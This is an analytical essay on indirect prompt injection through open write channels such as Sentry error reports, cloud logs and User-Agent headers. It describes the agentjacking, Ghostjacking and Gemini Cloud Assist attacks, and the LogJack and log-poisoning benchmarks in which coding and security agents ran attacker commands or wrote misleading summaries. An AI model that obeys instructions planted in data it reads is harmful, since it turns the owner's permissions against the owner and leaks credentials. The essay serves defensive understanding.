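# How unauthenticated write channels become instruction channels when AI agents read them

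## Why some data stores accept text from anyone

An open write channel lets anyone, or anyone with a public key or a free account, add text to a data store that they do not control and usually cannot read. Error-tracking services, server logs, contact forms and support desks all have one, as do public issue trackers, which anyone can also read. For decades, the people who ran the stores that outsiders could not read considered this safe enough because only their own staff and programs read the text. Companies now connect all of these stores to AI agents, which are language models that can call tools, such as a shell, a database or an email sender, and act on the results. When an agent reads a stranger's text from a store, that text can steer the agent, which has the owner's permissions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are placed in material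 that a model will read, not typed to it by its user.

### Open by necessity

Most of these stores would lose text they exist to collect if they required writers to identify themselves. A web page that crashes in a visitor's browser has to report the crash even if the visitor never logged in. A customer who is locked out of an account must be able to report the problem without logging in. People who find bugs in free software usually have no tie to its developers, so a bug tracker open only to project members would not receive their reports.

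The reasoning is clearest in error tracking. Sentry collects telemetry, the data that running software sends back about itself, especially error reports. Each project has a Data Source Name (DSN), a web address containing a public key, and every copy of the application carries that key. In *Data Source Name (DSN)*, Sentry calls these keys "safe to keep public" because they allow events to be submitted but not read. It acknowledges that anyone can send a project whatever they like, but says this is rare and suggests blocking the sender's address or replacing the key. In the forum thread *How does Sentry prevent spammers?*, someone answering for the company agreed that there was no automatic defence, but had heard of no trouble in practice and said that genuine crash reports nobody cared about were a bigger nuisance. A reply in another thread, *DSN private/public*, described the worst case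 as a stranger "sending events to your account" and added that every analytics service has the same problem. That was a fair estimate when people read the reports, because a false one wastes a morning of somebody's time.

Syslog, which Unix machines and network devices use to send log messages to a central collector, involves the same tradeoff and is much older than Sentry. *The BSD syslog Protocol* (Lonvick, 2001) explains that the collector cannot tell whether a message came from the machine named in it. Syslog began as a local service that wrote to files on the same machine, where the machine's integrity protected the messages, and administrators then extended the same trust to the network. Lonvick thought syslog's simplicity had helped tremendously in getting it accepted, and warned that making it less simple might reduce that benefit.

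Restricting write access had drawbacks even on a single computer. In the spring of 2000, a Red Hat Bugzilla discussion of forged log entries considered removing ordinary users' access to the log device. Nalin Dahyabhai replied that this would break many programs. A different kind of connection would have let the logging service identify each sender, but developers had already abandoned it to get around a denial-of-service problem.

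The owners had considered how strangers' text could do harm, and Lonvick's threat model covers most of the risks they saw. An attacker could fill the collector's disk with false messages, raise a false alarm about one machine and break into another while the staff investigated, or stop a critical process and then forge a notice that it had restarted. *Log Injection*, published by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), adds skewed statistics and entries that implicate an innocent party. Nearly all of these attacks do harm by making a person believe something false that the person could have checked. Lonvick noted that syslog messages were mostly human-readable, on the assumption that capable administrators would read them.

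The exception was text that attacked the program displaying or processing it. There, nobody had to believe anything.

### Three times stored text became active

Log forging is the mildest example. A plain log has one event per line, so if an application copies a visitor's input into the log unchanged, any text after a line break in that input looks like a separate, genuine entry. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) demonstrates this with a login form, where one failed attempt by a guest leaves two lines in the log and the extra line reports a failed attempt by the administrator. The fix is to restrict the characters allowed in a username and to escape the line break, which means writing it as a pair of visible characters so that the entry stays on one line. OpenSSF also prefers structured logs, which keep each field separate. A coding rule from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering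 Institute (SEI) prevents forged entries by indenting every line of a message after the first, so that only real entries start at the margin.

Stored cross-site scripting did more damage, because the reader was a web browser and browsers run the scripts they find in pages. The CERT Coordination Center's *Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests* (2000) describes the basic case. One visitor posts a message containing a script to a discussion board, the site sends the message to the next visitor, and that visitor's browser runs the script as if the site had written it. The script can then read what the page holds and send it elsewhere. The danger is greater when the reader has more privileges. Y-Security's *Testing for Stored Cross Site Scripting* (2025), a copy of a chapter from OWASP's testing guide, singles out the parts of an application that highly privileged users visit. When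 an administrator opens such a page, the administrator's browser carries out the attack automatically and may expose the tokens that keep the administrator logged in. Of the three precedents, this is the closest to the AI case, because a privileged insider opens text written by a stranger and the insider's own software acts on it.

The fix is again a form of escaping, in which the site encodes the characters that open and close a tag so that the browser displays them instead of treating them as code. The CERT Coordination Center advised developers to do this when generating the page and to list the characters they would allow. It warned that trying to strip dangerous characters out of the input left a number of risks unaddressed.

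The problem returned to logs in 2021 with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, a free logging library that developers have built into thousands of Java packages. According to the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the maintainers accepted a volunteer's addition in July 2013 that let the library look up outside resources. The lookups also worked inside log messages, so anyone who could get a suitable string logged could make the library fetch code from a server of their choosing and run it. Getting a string logged was very easy, because applications routinely log what strangers send them.

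An engineer at Alibaba reported the Log4j flaw on 24 November 2021. The Apache Software Foundation published a Log4j upgrade on 10 December, one day after details leaked. Analysts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0, because an attack was simple, needed no privileges and required no action by the victim. Five days after the disclosure, the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts to exploit the flaw every second. One of the developers' first changes stopped the library from interpreting lookups in messages by default. They needed three more releases that month to close related holes, and the US Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

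These flaws were repairable because each involved an interpreter with a fixed grammar, in which a line break, an angle bracket or a lookup expression has a special meaning and ordinary words have none. A developer can list the special characters and neutralise them, or can switch the interpretation off. Developers do not always do so. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input During Web Page Generation ('Cross-site Scripting')*, a page in a public catalogue of software flaws, counts 67,071 recorded vulnerabilities of this one type. Log forging persists too, and GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes an August 2026 entry for a logging package that escaped quotation marks but not line breaks. But each of those entries records a failure to apply a known rule, and applying the rule removes the flaw.

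### What happens when an agent reads

An agent reads differently. For example, a user asks an assistant to move a dentist's appointment to Thursday. The client, the program that runs the conversation, first requests a list of the available tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server is the connector for one service, and the calendar's server offers one tool for searching events and another for changing them. The client passes this list to the language model along with the user's request.

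The model can't change the calendar directly because it can only produce text. Instead, it writes a tool call, a short piece of text that names the search tool and what to search for. The client runs the call, receives the appointment as text, and adds it to the model's context. The model then writes another call to change the time, and the client runs it under the user's own login. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides this exchange into eight stages and notes that the middle ones can repeat, with each result feeding the next call.

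The user's request and the calendar entry both reach the model as text, and the model's next call depends on all of it. If the entry contains a sentence that reads like an order, the model may treat it as one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an email search that returns a message asking for a project folder to be deleted.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this weakness indirect prompt injection. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues placed instructions in material that an application was likely to retrieve, and showed that they took effect in Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications built on GPT-4. In passive delivery, the attacker plants text on a web page or in a code repository and waits. In active delivery, the attacker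 sends the text, for example by email to someone whose assistant processes the inbox. An open write channel allows active delivery without even an email address. The researchers also observed that an attacker might not have to spell out the steps, since the model could work towards a stated goal by itself. They concluded that when a model is connected to outside sources, processing untrusted text is comparable to executing untrusted code.

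### No boundary to repair

That comparison invites the hope that somebody will find the equivalent of escaping. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, makes the best-known argument against it. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. In an SQL injection, text from a web form becomes part of the query, so a visitor can read or alter the whole database. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database engine cannot take anything the visitor types for a command.

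A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the line may work just as the recruiter's own instruction does. Researchers are trying to detect such lines, to train models to give the developer's instructions priority, and to mark outside text as data. David C accepts that some of this makes attacks harder, but he argues that all of it tries to add a distinction the underlying technology does not have. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

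This argument rests on how current models work and doesn't prove that no future design could do better. It does explain why the older repairs don't carry over to language models. Escaping the line break in a forged log entry removes the false second event, but the sentence is still there for a model to read. Nobody can list all the dangerous words, because an attacker can phrase the same request in endless ways. The Log4j repair was to stop interpreting the text at all, but an owner shows a log to a language model so that the model will interpret it.

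David C proposes a different comparison, with the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing information was lost. In Hardy's account, the compiler was acting for both the company and the user, and had no way to record whose authority it was using for each request.

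Hardy proposed solving this with capabilities, tokens that identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The user would hand over a capability for the debugging file, the compiler would hold its own for the statistics file, and it could not use one in place of the other. This solution depends on the program keeping each party's input separate. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable", since the owner's wishes and the stranger's text reach the model as one sequence. He advises assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting what the agent can do when they do.

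Another of Hardy's observations fits open write channels even better. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler permission to write in the system directory. To foresee the problem, somebody would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file. Similarly, Sentry's reasoning about its public error-reporting key held as long as the people and programs reading the reports did not follow instructions in them. A customer can make that reasoning fail by connecting an agent, even if Sentry changes nothing about the key.

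Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) argue in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* that designers of automated log analysis should assume attackers write part of the telemetry, because cloud providers record names and other strings exactly as outsiders enter them. They compared their design with six earlier systems for detecting or investigating attacks and found that none treated telemetry as untrusted. Their prototype does not yet include the full defence they recommend.

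## Forged error reports in Sentry and the coding agents that read them

In June 2026 the Israeli start-up Tenet Security showed that a forged error report in Sentry could lead a coding agent to run a stranger's program on a developer's computer. A coding agent is an AI agent that reads and edits source code and runs commands in a terminal, often with all the permissions of the developer who started it. The technique, which Tenet named "agentjacking", is indirect prompt injection through an open write channel. *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) presents it as a new class of attack, but also says, more accurately, that the exploit itself was not new and that what mattered was how easily it worked and on what scale. The case is important because Tenet tried the technique on the Sentry projects of real companies.

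### From a public key to a developer's terminal

The attack starts from a project's DSN, the public key that lets anyone submit error reports but not read them. A website can hardly keep this key secret, because each visitor's browser needs it to report errors, and visitors can inspect anything their browsers receive. Preventing outsiders from reading the reports protects the customer's data, but it doesn't protect the person or program that later opens them.

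Sentry suggests blocking the sender or replacing the key, remedies suited to a flood of junk reports. But nobody has a reason to block the sender of a single forged report until an agent has acted on it, and the replacement key becomes public as soon as the website uses it.

An attacker sends Sentry a report of an error that never happened. Sentry accepts and processes it like a real crash, according to *Agentjacking is operational* (2026), a post by Hyrax, a company that sells automated code review. The report contains what looks like advice on fixing the error, including a command. The advice is formatted in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and blocks of code. The report stays in the project among the genuine ones until someone asks an agent to deal with them.

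A developer makes a routine request for the agent to fix the project's unresolved errors, the agent requests them from Sentry's MCP server, and the server returns the forged report. Muncaster explains in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (2026) that the attacker's Markdown looks identical to the server's standard layout for errors. Sentry therefore appears to the agent to recommend running a command. As in log forging, a stranger's text passes for text written by the system that stores it, but here the attacker uses headings instead of line breaks.

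The agent then runs the command through the terminal access it has for its normal work; Sentry's MCP server only delivers the text. In Tenet Security's tests, the command downloaded and ran a package from npm, the public registry where JavaScript programmers share code. Hackread's *Agentjacking* points out that a malicious package could run with the permissions of the developer's account. According to Tenet, an attacker could then reach cloud keys, GitHub tokens, Git credentials and the addresses of private code repositories.

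A developer reading a forged Sentry report might look for the faulty line in the source code, or wonder why Sentry was recommending a package nobody had heard of. A coding agent can read the same source code, so the agents in Tenet's tests had the means to be suspicious, but they usually ran the command anyway. Tenet argues that an agent is easier to fool than a developer because it cannot verify whether a report came from a real crash. It would be safer to say that the agents did not verify this.

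Tenet also stresses that somebody had authorised every step. Sentry accepts reports from anyone, the developer had connected the agent to Sentry, and programmers install npm packages all the time. Firewalls and the monitoring software on company laptops look for unauthorised actions, so in Tenet's view they had nothing to detect. The full title of Tenet's post ends with "and Nothing Catches It", which goes too far, because a control can stop the attack without recognising it, hard as it is to recognise. Coker's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026), published in August, lists the recommendations Tenet made after its follow-up research. The first is to block outbound network access by default, which Tenet said would by itself stop both the download and the theft of data.

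### What Tenet counted

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with a DSN that would accept forged reports. Hyrax adds that 71 of them ranked among the million most popular websites. Tenet calls all these organisations exposed, but it counted open write channels without showing how many of the organisations had an agent reading the reports, so fewer may have been at risk. However, Tenet can't have found every usable key. Sentry's design makes the key of every browser application public, and SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* says close to four million developers rely on Sentry.

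Better evidence is that Tenet saw more than 100 agents act on its forged reports. Someone must have connected each agent to Sentry, allowed it to run commands and set it to work on open errors, so the combination that the attack needs does occur in ordinary companies. The affected organisations that Hyrax lists include a company whose parent is worth around $250 billion, a hosting provider worth $2 billion, a scientific computing firm, several start-ups and a cloud security vendor. Muncaster reports Tenet's warning that an attacker could send one forged report to thousands of projects at once, so the attack would not need a high success rate.

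Published accounts differ on what the figure of 100 refers to. Tenet's post counts agents, while Hackread counts organisations whose assistants ran the test code. The Hacker News reports that Tenet tried the attack on over 100 organisations, so it could have failed at some of them.

The 85% success rate is harder to interpret because neither The Hacker News nor Muncaster says what it is a percentage of. The Hacker News describes it as a rate "against injected errors" across widely used coding assistants, and Muncaster as a rate across the most popular agents. It could be a percentage of the organisations, of the forged reports Tenet sent, or of the times an agent read one.

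The 85% seems most likely to be a share of the times an agent read a report. A report that no agent opens can't succeed, so an 85% success rate across all reports sent would mean that nearly every organisation had a connected agent and happened to use it on open errors during the test. Pinggy's *Agentjacking* (2026) says, however, that one forged report has an 85% chance of getting a reader's own agent to run the attacker's code, which would be true only if the agent were certain to read the report. Hyrax puts the 85% beside the 2,388 organisations in its headline, although it describes the tests as covering a little over 100.

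According to the consultancy Propelex's post *Every Step Was Authorized* (2026), the failures occurred when the agent stopped to ask for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command. If that is right, the 85% depends heavily on how developers had configured their agents and doesn't measure how well the models could spot a forgery. Muncaster, Hackread and The Hacker News do not report this detail.

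Tenet ran the tests with its own npm package. According to Propelex, the package confirmed which credentials it could reach and sent limited metadata back to Tenet, marked as part of a responsible disclosure. Hackread says the tests ended on 17 June, but Tenet's 9 June post already contains the main totals.

It is unclear whether the organisations had agreed to take part. Propelex says they had. Tenet writes of "controlled testing" and says it used only Sentry's public interfaces and breached nothing, which doesn't settle the question. Organisations that volunteer for such a test probably use coding agents already, so their results would be a poor guide to the average Sentry customer. Without consent, the sample would be closer to real conditions, but Tenet would have run its code on people's machines without their agreement.

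The documented cases are all Tenet's own tests. Tech Jacks Solutions warns of "active exploitation reported through June 21", but names no incident and lists Tenet's research as its only verified source. Hyrax calls the attack "operational", and CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* describes several Fortune 500 companies as compromised, but both descriptions refer to Tenet's tests. The lack of a known criminal case is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a forged report looks like any other and the command that follows looks like the developer's own work.

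### Telling the agents to be careful

Tenet tested the widely used coding agents Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Hackread reports that the attack worked on Windows, on macOS and in automated cloud pipelines. Muncaster and Hackread name these products but not the language models inside them. They also don't give a separate success rate for each agent, so the reported results don't show whether one was safer than another.

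Hyrax describes one Codex agent running in a sandbox, a restricted environment, inside a company's automated build system. Hyrax says network restrictions made no difference because the command arrived in data the agent had been asked to read. But the agent would still have needed an outbound connection to download Tenet's package, so the sandbox presumably allowed one. Daniel Vaughan's *Agentjacking* (2026), a guide to defending Codex, notes that Codex's default mode blocks network access while the agent executes commands. Stolen credentials could not leave the machine under that setting.

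Tenet also tried instructing the agents to ignore untrusted data, but Muncaster reports that they still ran the command. This may be partly because such a warning works only if the agent recognises which data is untrusted. The forged advice looked like Sentry's own, and a developer who asks an agent to fix the errors in Sentry has more or less told it to rely on Sentry. The warning is also, as David C describes, just one more piece of text for the model to weigh against the rest. Tenet likewise calls the weakness a limitation of the models, not a misconfiguration that someone could patch.

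Hyrax concludes that better-worded prompts are not a reliable control. Tenet's result supports that, but neither Hyrax nor Muncaster reports how often the agents ran the command with and without the warning, so the warning may still have prevented some attacks.

### Sentry's answer and the argument over the fix

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. According to Hyrax, Sentry's leadership replied the same day, acknowledged the issue and declined to fix it at the root, calling it "technically not defensible". Hyrax gives that phrase in two different word orders, so it may not be Sentry's exact wording. Sentry did turn on a filter that blocks one string. Hackread attributes its account of the response to Tenet, and neither Hackread nor The Hacker News quotes anyone at Sentry by name. Daniel Vaughan adds that Sentry left the underlying problem to the companies that make models and agents,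 but The Hacker News, which he cites for this, doesn't report it.

Sentry's position is strongest on how it receives reports, because a forged report and a genuine one can both come from a browser it has never seen before, using the same public key. Requiring a secret key wouldn't help a website, which couldn't keep it secret, though some other applications could. Vaughan calls Sentry's answer "architecturally honest" because the company designed the service to accept whatever arrives from software it doesn't control.

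Sentry can do little at that stage, because an attacker can get past the filter by changing the wording. Tenet later automated this kind of rewording in a laboratory test that SecurityWeek describes. One AI session kept revising an attack until a second session, which had refused earlier versions, carried it out. The refusals show that agents do not obey every planted instruction they read.

Sentry has more options when it sends reports out. It provides both the MCP server and the service that collects the reports, so it can know which parts of a report came from outside. The forged advice was convincing because the server let those parts imitate Sentry's own text. If the server escaped the Markdown, an attacker's headings would appear as ordinary characters and the imitation would fail. The server could also label the outside parts as unverified. The agent could still read the advice and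 might still follow it. "Not defensible" is therefore fair if it means that Sentry can't rule the attack out, but Sentry could make it harder.

The Next Web's *Agentjacking* called the disagreement the real story, under the heading "Nobody wants to own the fix". Propelex largely sides with Sentry and attributes the flaw to the trust involved in MCP connections, since any connected service that passes on outsiders' text has the same weakness. Vaughan gives part of the job to customers, arguing that someone who checks only an MCP server's code will miss the risk and also has to ask where the server gets its data and whether outsiders can write there.

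Tenet concluded that the only place left to stop the attack was the agent's runtime, when the agent is about to act. Tenet sells runtime protection. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the company's commercial launch on 17 June, eight days after the date on Tenet's post, and tied the launch to the agentjacking research. Hackread notes that Tenet has also released a free tool to protect Cursor and Claude Code.

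Hyrax instead recommends that reviewers look for suspicious changes before an agent's code is merged, which again matches what it sells. This review would come too late to stop the attack that Tenet demonstrated, because the command runs while the agent is still investigating the error. An attacker can also steal credentials without changing the project's code.

### When Sentry's own agent passes on the advice

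Tenet's next demonstration made Sentry's position harder to defend. On 9 August 2026, at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas, Tenet presented "Ghostjacking", a set of attacks through several services. In the Sentry version, according to SecurityWeek, Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, read a forged report and adopted the attacker's fix as its own. A coding agent that trusted Seer then received the fix and ran the attacker's code.

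Coker writes that Tenet reported these findings to Sentry in June. Neither Coker nor SecurityWeek includes a reply from Sentry or a success rate for the attack through Seer. Both articles mention a success rate of nine in ten, but it comes from tests against Claude Code using the network company Cloudflare's service. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes all the reported attacks as controlled laboratory tests, so this demonstration, unlike the June research, has no evidence from working companies.

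Even so, the extra step defeats a simple labelling scheme. In the June attack, the stranger's words reached the coding agent inside an error report, where they could have been labelled as outside text. Once Seer restates the advice, it comes from Sentry's own product, and a label on the original report helps only if Seer repeats it in its answer. The extra step also shifts responsibility for the agent that reads the report to Sentry, which supplies Seer. In June, Sentry could fairly have replied that its customers had chosen to connect their own agents to a channel that accepts text from anyone.

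## Outsiders' text in cloud logs and the assistants that explain them

Sentry accepts error reports from anyone who has a project's key. Outsiders can also get text into a web server's log, even though only the owner's server writes to it, because much of what the server records comes from visitors. When a browser requests a page, it sends the page's address and a line called the User-Agent, which gives the browser's name and version, and the server copies both into the log. Google Cloud's log format describes the User-Agent field as the user agent "sent by the client". Servers can't verify it, so a visitor can send a paragraph of instructions instead of a browser's name.

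*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists other fields that outsiders control, including DNS queries, web request bodies and the usernames people try at a login prompt. In a test, the security company LevelBlue put an instruction in the username of an attempted remote login, hoping that a model summarising the log would name a different machine as the source. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) adds application errors, because a program that fails on a visitor's input usually includes that input in its error message.

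Some of these fields hold a lot of text. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands and read email, copied two headers from incoming connections into its own logs without filtering them. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) found that these headers could hold almost 14,800 characters, or several pages of prose. OpenClaw read the same logs when its user asked it for help with a fault.

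Authenticating the log's writer does not help, because the writer is the owner's own server. The attacker does not need a key like Sentry's DSN, or even a successful request. SecurityWeek reported that in a test Tenet Security presented in August 2026, Cloudflare's firewall blocked the malicious request and then logged it word for word. Pandey and Bhujang point out that one request can carry both an attempted break-in and an instruction to play it down. The owner can hardly stop recording such fields, since investigators rely on them to see what an attacker tried.

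### A phishing link in Gemini's explanation

Google Cloud customers can click "Explain this log entry" and get a summary from Gemini Cloud Assist, an assistant built on Google's Gemini models. In *The Trifecta*, the security company Tenable reports that the assistant read the raw log text. Its researchers set up a mock victim with a small web program on Google Cloud, then sent the program a request with instructions in the User-Agent header. Google's logging service stored the request as usual. When the researchers, now playing the victim, asked Gemini about the entry, its summary contained the attacker's message and a phishing link. Tenable's video shows the attacker obtaining the victim's login details.

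Tenable wrote the text so that the User-Agent field seemed to end early and the instructions seemed to lie outside the log entry. Log forgers use line breaks in much the same way. Structured logs keep fields apart only for a program that follows the format's rules, and a language model treats the punctuation around a field as more text to interpret.

The victim had little chance of noticing the planted text, because Gemini shortened its display of the material it had received and showed the text only if the user opened "Additional prompt details". The raw entry would have shown a browser with an unusually long name, but a user who clicked the button saw a tidy explanation inside Google's own console. The victim did not even have to select the poisoned entry, since Tenable found that ordinary questions, such as which function had run most recently, also led Gemini to read the logs.

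Tenable argued that an attacker could also use planted text to steal information about a customer's cloud resources. Gemini Cloud Assist could query Google's inventory of those resources, so the attacker might instruct it to look up which were public or had badly set permissions, and to put the answer in a link. If the user clicked it, the attacker would receive the information. Tenable wrote that this "should be possible" because Gemini had the necessary permission, but demonstrated only the phishing link. It did show that Gemini could be made to leak data, by extracting a mock user's saved information through a separate flaw in Gemini's web-browsing tool.

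The larger attack probably would not have worked through the button. Google Cloud's *Summarize log entries with Gemini assistance* states that the logging service sends the assistant only the text of the entry, and that the response includes no context from other entries or resources. If that was already true when Tenable ran its tests, an attacker who wanted the inventory would have had to wait for the customer to ask Gemini a broader question. Tenable also pointed out that, because the attack required no login, someone could send the same text to large numbers of public Google Cloud services and wait for any of the owners to ask Gemini about their logs.

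Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024. Google confirmed it two weeks later, paid a bounty in February and had a fix in place by 5 March 2025, according to Tenable's advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, which rates the risk as medium. Google stopped log summaries from displaying clickable links. Links now appear as plain text with their addresses written out, so users can see where a phishing link leads. The change also makes the suggested data theft harder, because the victim would have to copy a strange address into a browser.

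The change affects only what Gemini displays. Gemini still has to read the User-Agent, and plain text can also mislead. Link filters can fail too, as in an attack CyberScoop reported against Grafana, a dashboard for monitoring data, in which an outsider's web address carried instructions to Grafana's AI. Researchers at the security company Noma got past Grafana's link filter with an address that the filter accepted as safe but the browser treated as an outside server. Developers can fix that kind of mistake because web addresses have a fixed syntax.

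Tenable researcher Liv Matan also examined Microsoft's equivalent assistant, Azure Copilot. In the conference talk *Read Between The Logs*, Matan (2025) said that it "does not yet seem to be mature enough" to be susceptible. If missing features protected it, Microsoft would remove that protection by adding them.

### Summaries that leave out the attack

Pandey and Bhujang measured how much damage planted text can do when a model only gives advice. They studied assistants for security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's systems for intrusions. They had gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, label log entries as harmless or malicious, summarise them, or recommend a response. Each test used 200 synthetic entries, and the researchers planted text only in the 120 that recorded attacks.

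Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. Without defences, text that imitated the log's structure and a finished verdict succeeded in 96% of cases. The model usually left the attack out, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act. It rarely labelled the attack harmless, so an alarm triggered by malicious events with a "harmless" label would have missed nearly all of these failures.

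For labelling, the most effective text falsely claimed the authority of a security administrator, and the model labelled 68% of the attacks harmless. Marking each field and telling the model that the contents were untrusted reduced this to 15%. When Pandey and Bhujang also restricted the answer to a fixed set of labels, the rate rose to 33%. Restricting the answer stops the model from repeating an attacker's words, but the model still reads them before choosing a label.

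Averaged over all tasks and types of text, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defences to 11.8% with the strongest. These averages understate the problem, because two of the four types of text rarely or never worked and an attacker would use the other two. Text imitating the log's structure still spoiled 38% of summaries under the defence with the best average.

*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks succeeding much more often on three production models. Its benchmark has 12,847 log entries, a fifth of them with planted text meant to hide activity, raise false alarms, extract information or take over the output. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Combining input filters, firmer prompts and output checks reduced this to 8.4%. The researchers also split instructions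 across several log entries, so that no entry would contain a complete instruction if a filter checked them one at a time. These attacks succeeded 76.4% of the time.

Vendors disagree about how much such findings matter. LevelBlue found a way to influence a Microsoft product's summaries of Windows event logs, and Microsoft's security team decided the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. Google had paid Tenable for a similar discovery. One difference is that Tenable could show a phishing link, whereas an incomplete summary does harm only if an analyst relies on it.

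### LogJack and the agents that run repairs

Some agents go beyond summarizing logs and also diagnose problems and run commands to fix them. Shah built the LogJack benchmark to test how often such an agent runs a command that a stranger has planted in the logs. Shah calls all 42 items in the benchmark payloads, but ten are harmless controls. The other 32 contain planted commands, six of which would run an attacker's code. The rest have aims such as widening access permissions or copying data out.

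Shah stored the items in real Amazon cloud accounts, in five kinds of record: general application logs, error reports, automated software build output, account activity records, and logs from small on-demand programs. The agent had three tools for reading and two for running commands. The test program intercepted every command before it took effect and ended the trial at the first dangerous one.

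Shah tested eight models under three sets of instructions. In the "active" condition, Shah told the model that it was a debugging assistant and could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" condition added an instruction to report its findings and not make repairs. In the "encouraged" condition, Shah told the model to use its tools and to execute a fix directly once it had identified one. Shah ran each item five times per model in each condition, which gives 160 trials on the planted commands.

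The main measure, the hijack rate, counts a trial only if the first dangerous command matches the planted one word for word. A second measure, the influence rate, counts any dangerous command.

| Model | Hijack rate, active | Influence rate, active | Hijack rate, passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
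| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The order not to make repairs worked very well for every model except Llama. It ruled out every repair, whoever had suggested it, so the agent did not have to recognise untrusted text, as it did with the warning that failed in Tenet's Sentry tests. The drawback is that the agent no longer fixes anything. The agent also still has the tools, so it can disobey the order, and Llama ran the planted command in almost a third of the trials.

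For the encouraged condition, Shah gives results only for the six commands that would run an attacker's code and for the harmless controls. GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22 in the active condition, and Kimi in nine, up from five. Llama ran it less often, in 19 trials, down from 29, and Shah does not explain why. Neither Claude model ran any of these six commands under any instructions.

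Some of the harmless control logs described incidents that had already been resolved and listed the completed steps. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of the active trials on harmless logs, so part of its hijack rate reflects a tendency to carry out any repair it reads about. Shah comments that such an agent is dangerous even without an attacker. Devstral's stated reason for running one planted command was that the resolution was "documented in the logs".

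Noticing an attack did not always mean resisting it. Opus flagged the planted text in 128 of its 160 active trials and Sonnet in 115, yet Opus ran planted commands and Sonnet did not. Gemini once recognised a command as suspicious and removed the outside address the command would have sent data to, but still ran the rest, which would have changed a setting in a live system.

### Why the guardrails missed it

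Cloud companies sell guardrails, which are separate classifiers that scan text for prompt injection before a model acts on it. Shah ran all 32 planted items through several of them, but let the text through whatever the result so that the scans would not affect the agents. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one item, the most blatant, and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from the company ProtectAI also caught one, but wrongly flagged a harmless control. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail had no score because agents receive log text through tool calls, and it does not inspect the results of those calls.

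Shah reports that the guardrails detected the same commands when they appeared without the surrounding log. The timestamps, service names and error messages made an attack look like routine operations text. Disguise also affected the models. GPT-4o resisted one blatant attack in all five trials, but in all five it obeyed one that cited an invented company procedure. Such attacks are hard to classify because genuine logs and incident reports also contain recommended commands, and a classifier that flagged them all would block advice that the owner wants the agent to find.

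Checking the agent's outgoing commands worked somewhat better, because a command that pipes a downloaded file into a shell looks much the same whatever text prompted it. Shah reported Model Armor's failure to Google, which replied that bypasses of its AI guardrails were out of scope for its reward programme, however serious. Google treated the Gemini Cloud Assist flaw differently, perhaps because in that case the attacker reached a user through a specific Google product.

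### What a score of zero means

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none of the planted commands word for word in 160 active trials, while Llama, given the same items, tools and instructions, did so at a rate of 86.2%. The gap is far too wide for chance, so it is strong evidence of a difference between the two models and a good reason to choose Sonnet over Llama for this job.

Sonnet's success in all 160 trials is weaker evidence of how often it would fail in use. If a model fails with probability *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper end of Shah's 95% confidence interval is the failure rate at which that chance is 2.5%, which for 160 trials is 2.3%. But the trials were 32 items repeated five times each. If a model tends to respond to an item the same way each time, there were only about 32 independent tests, and the same calculation allows a failure rate of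 up to 11%.

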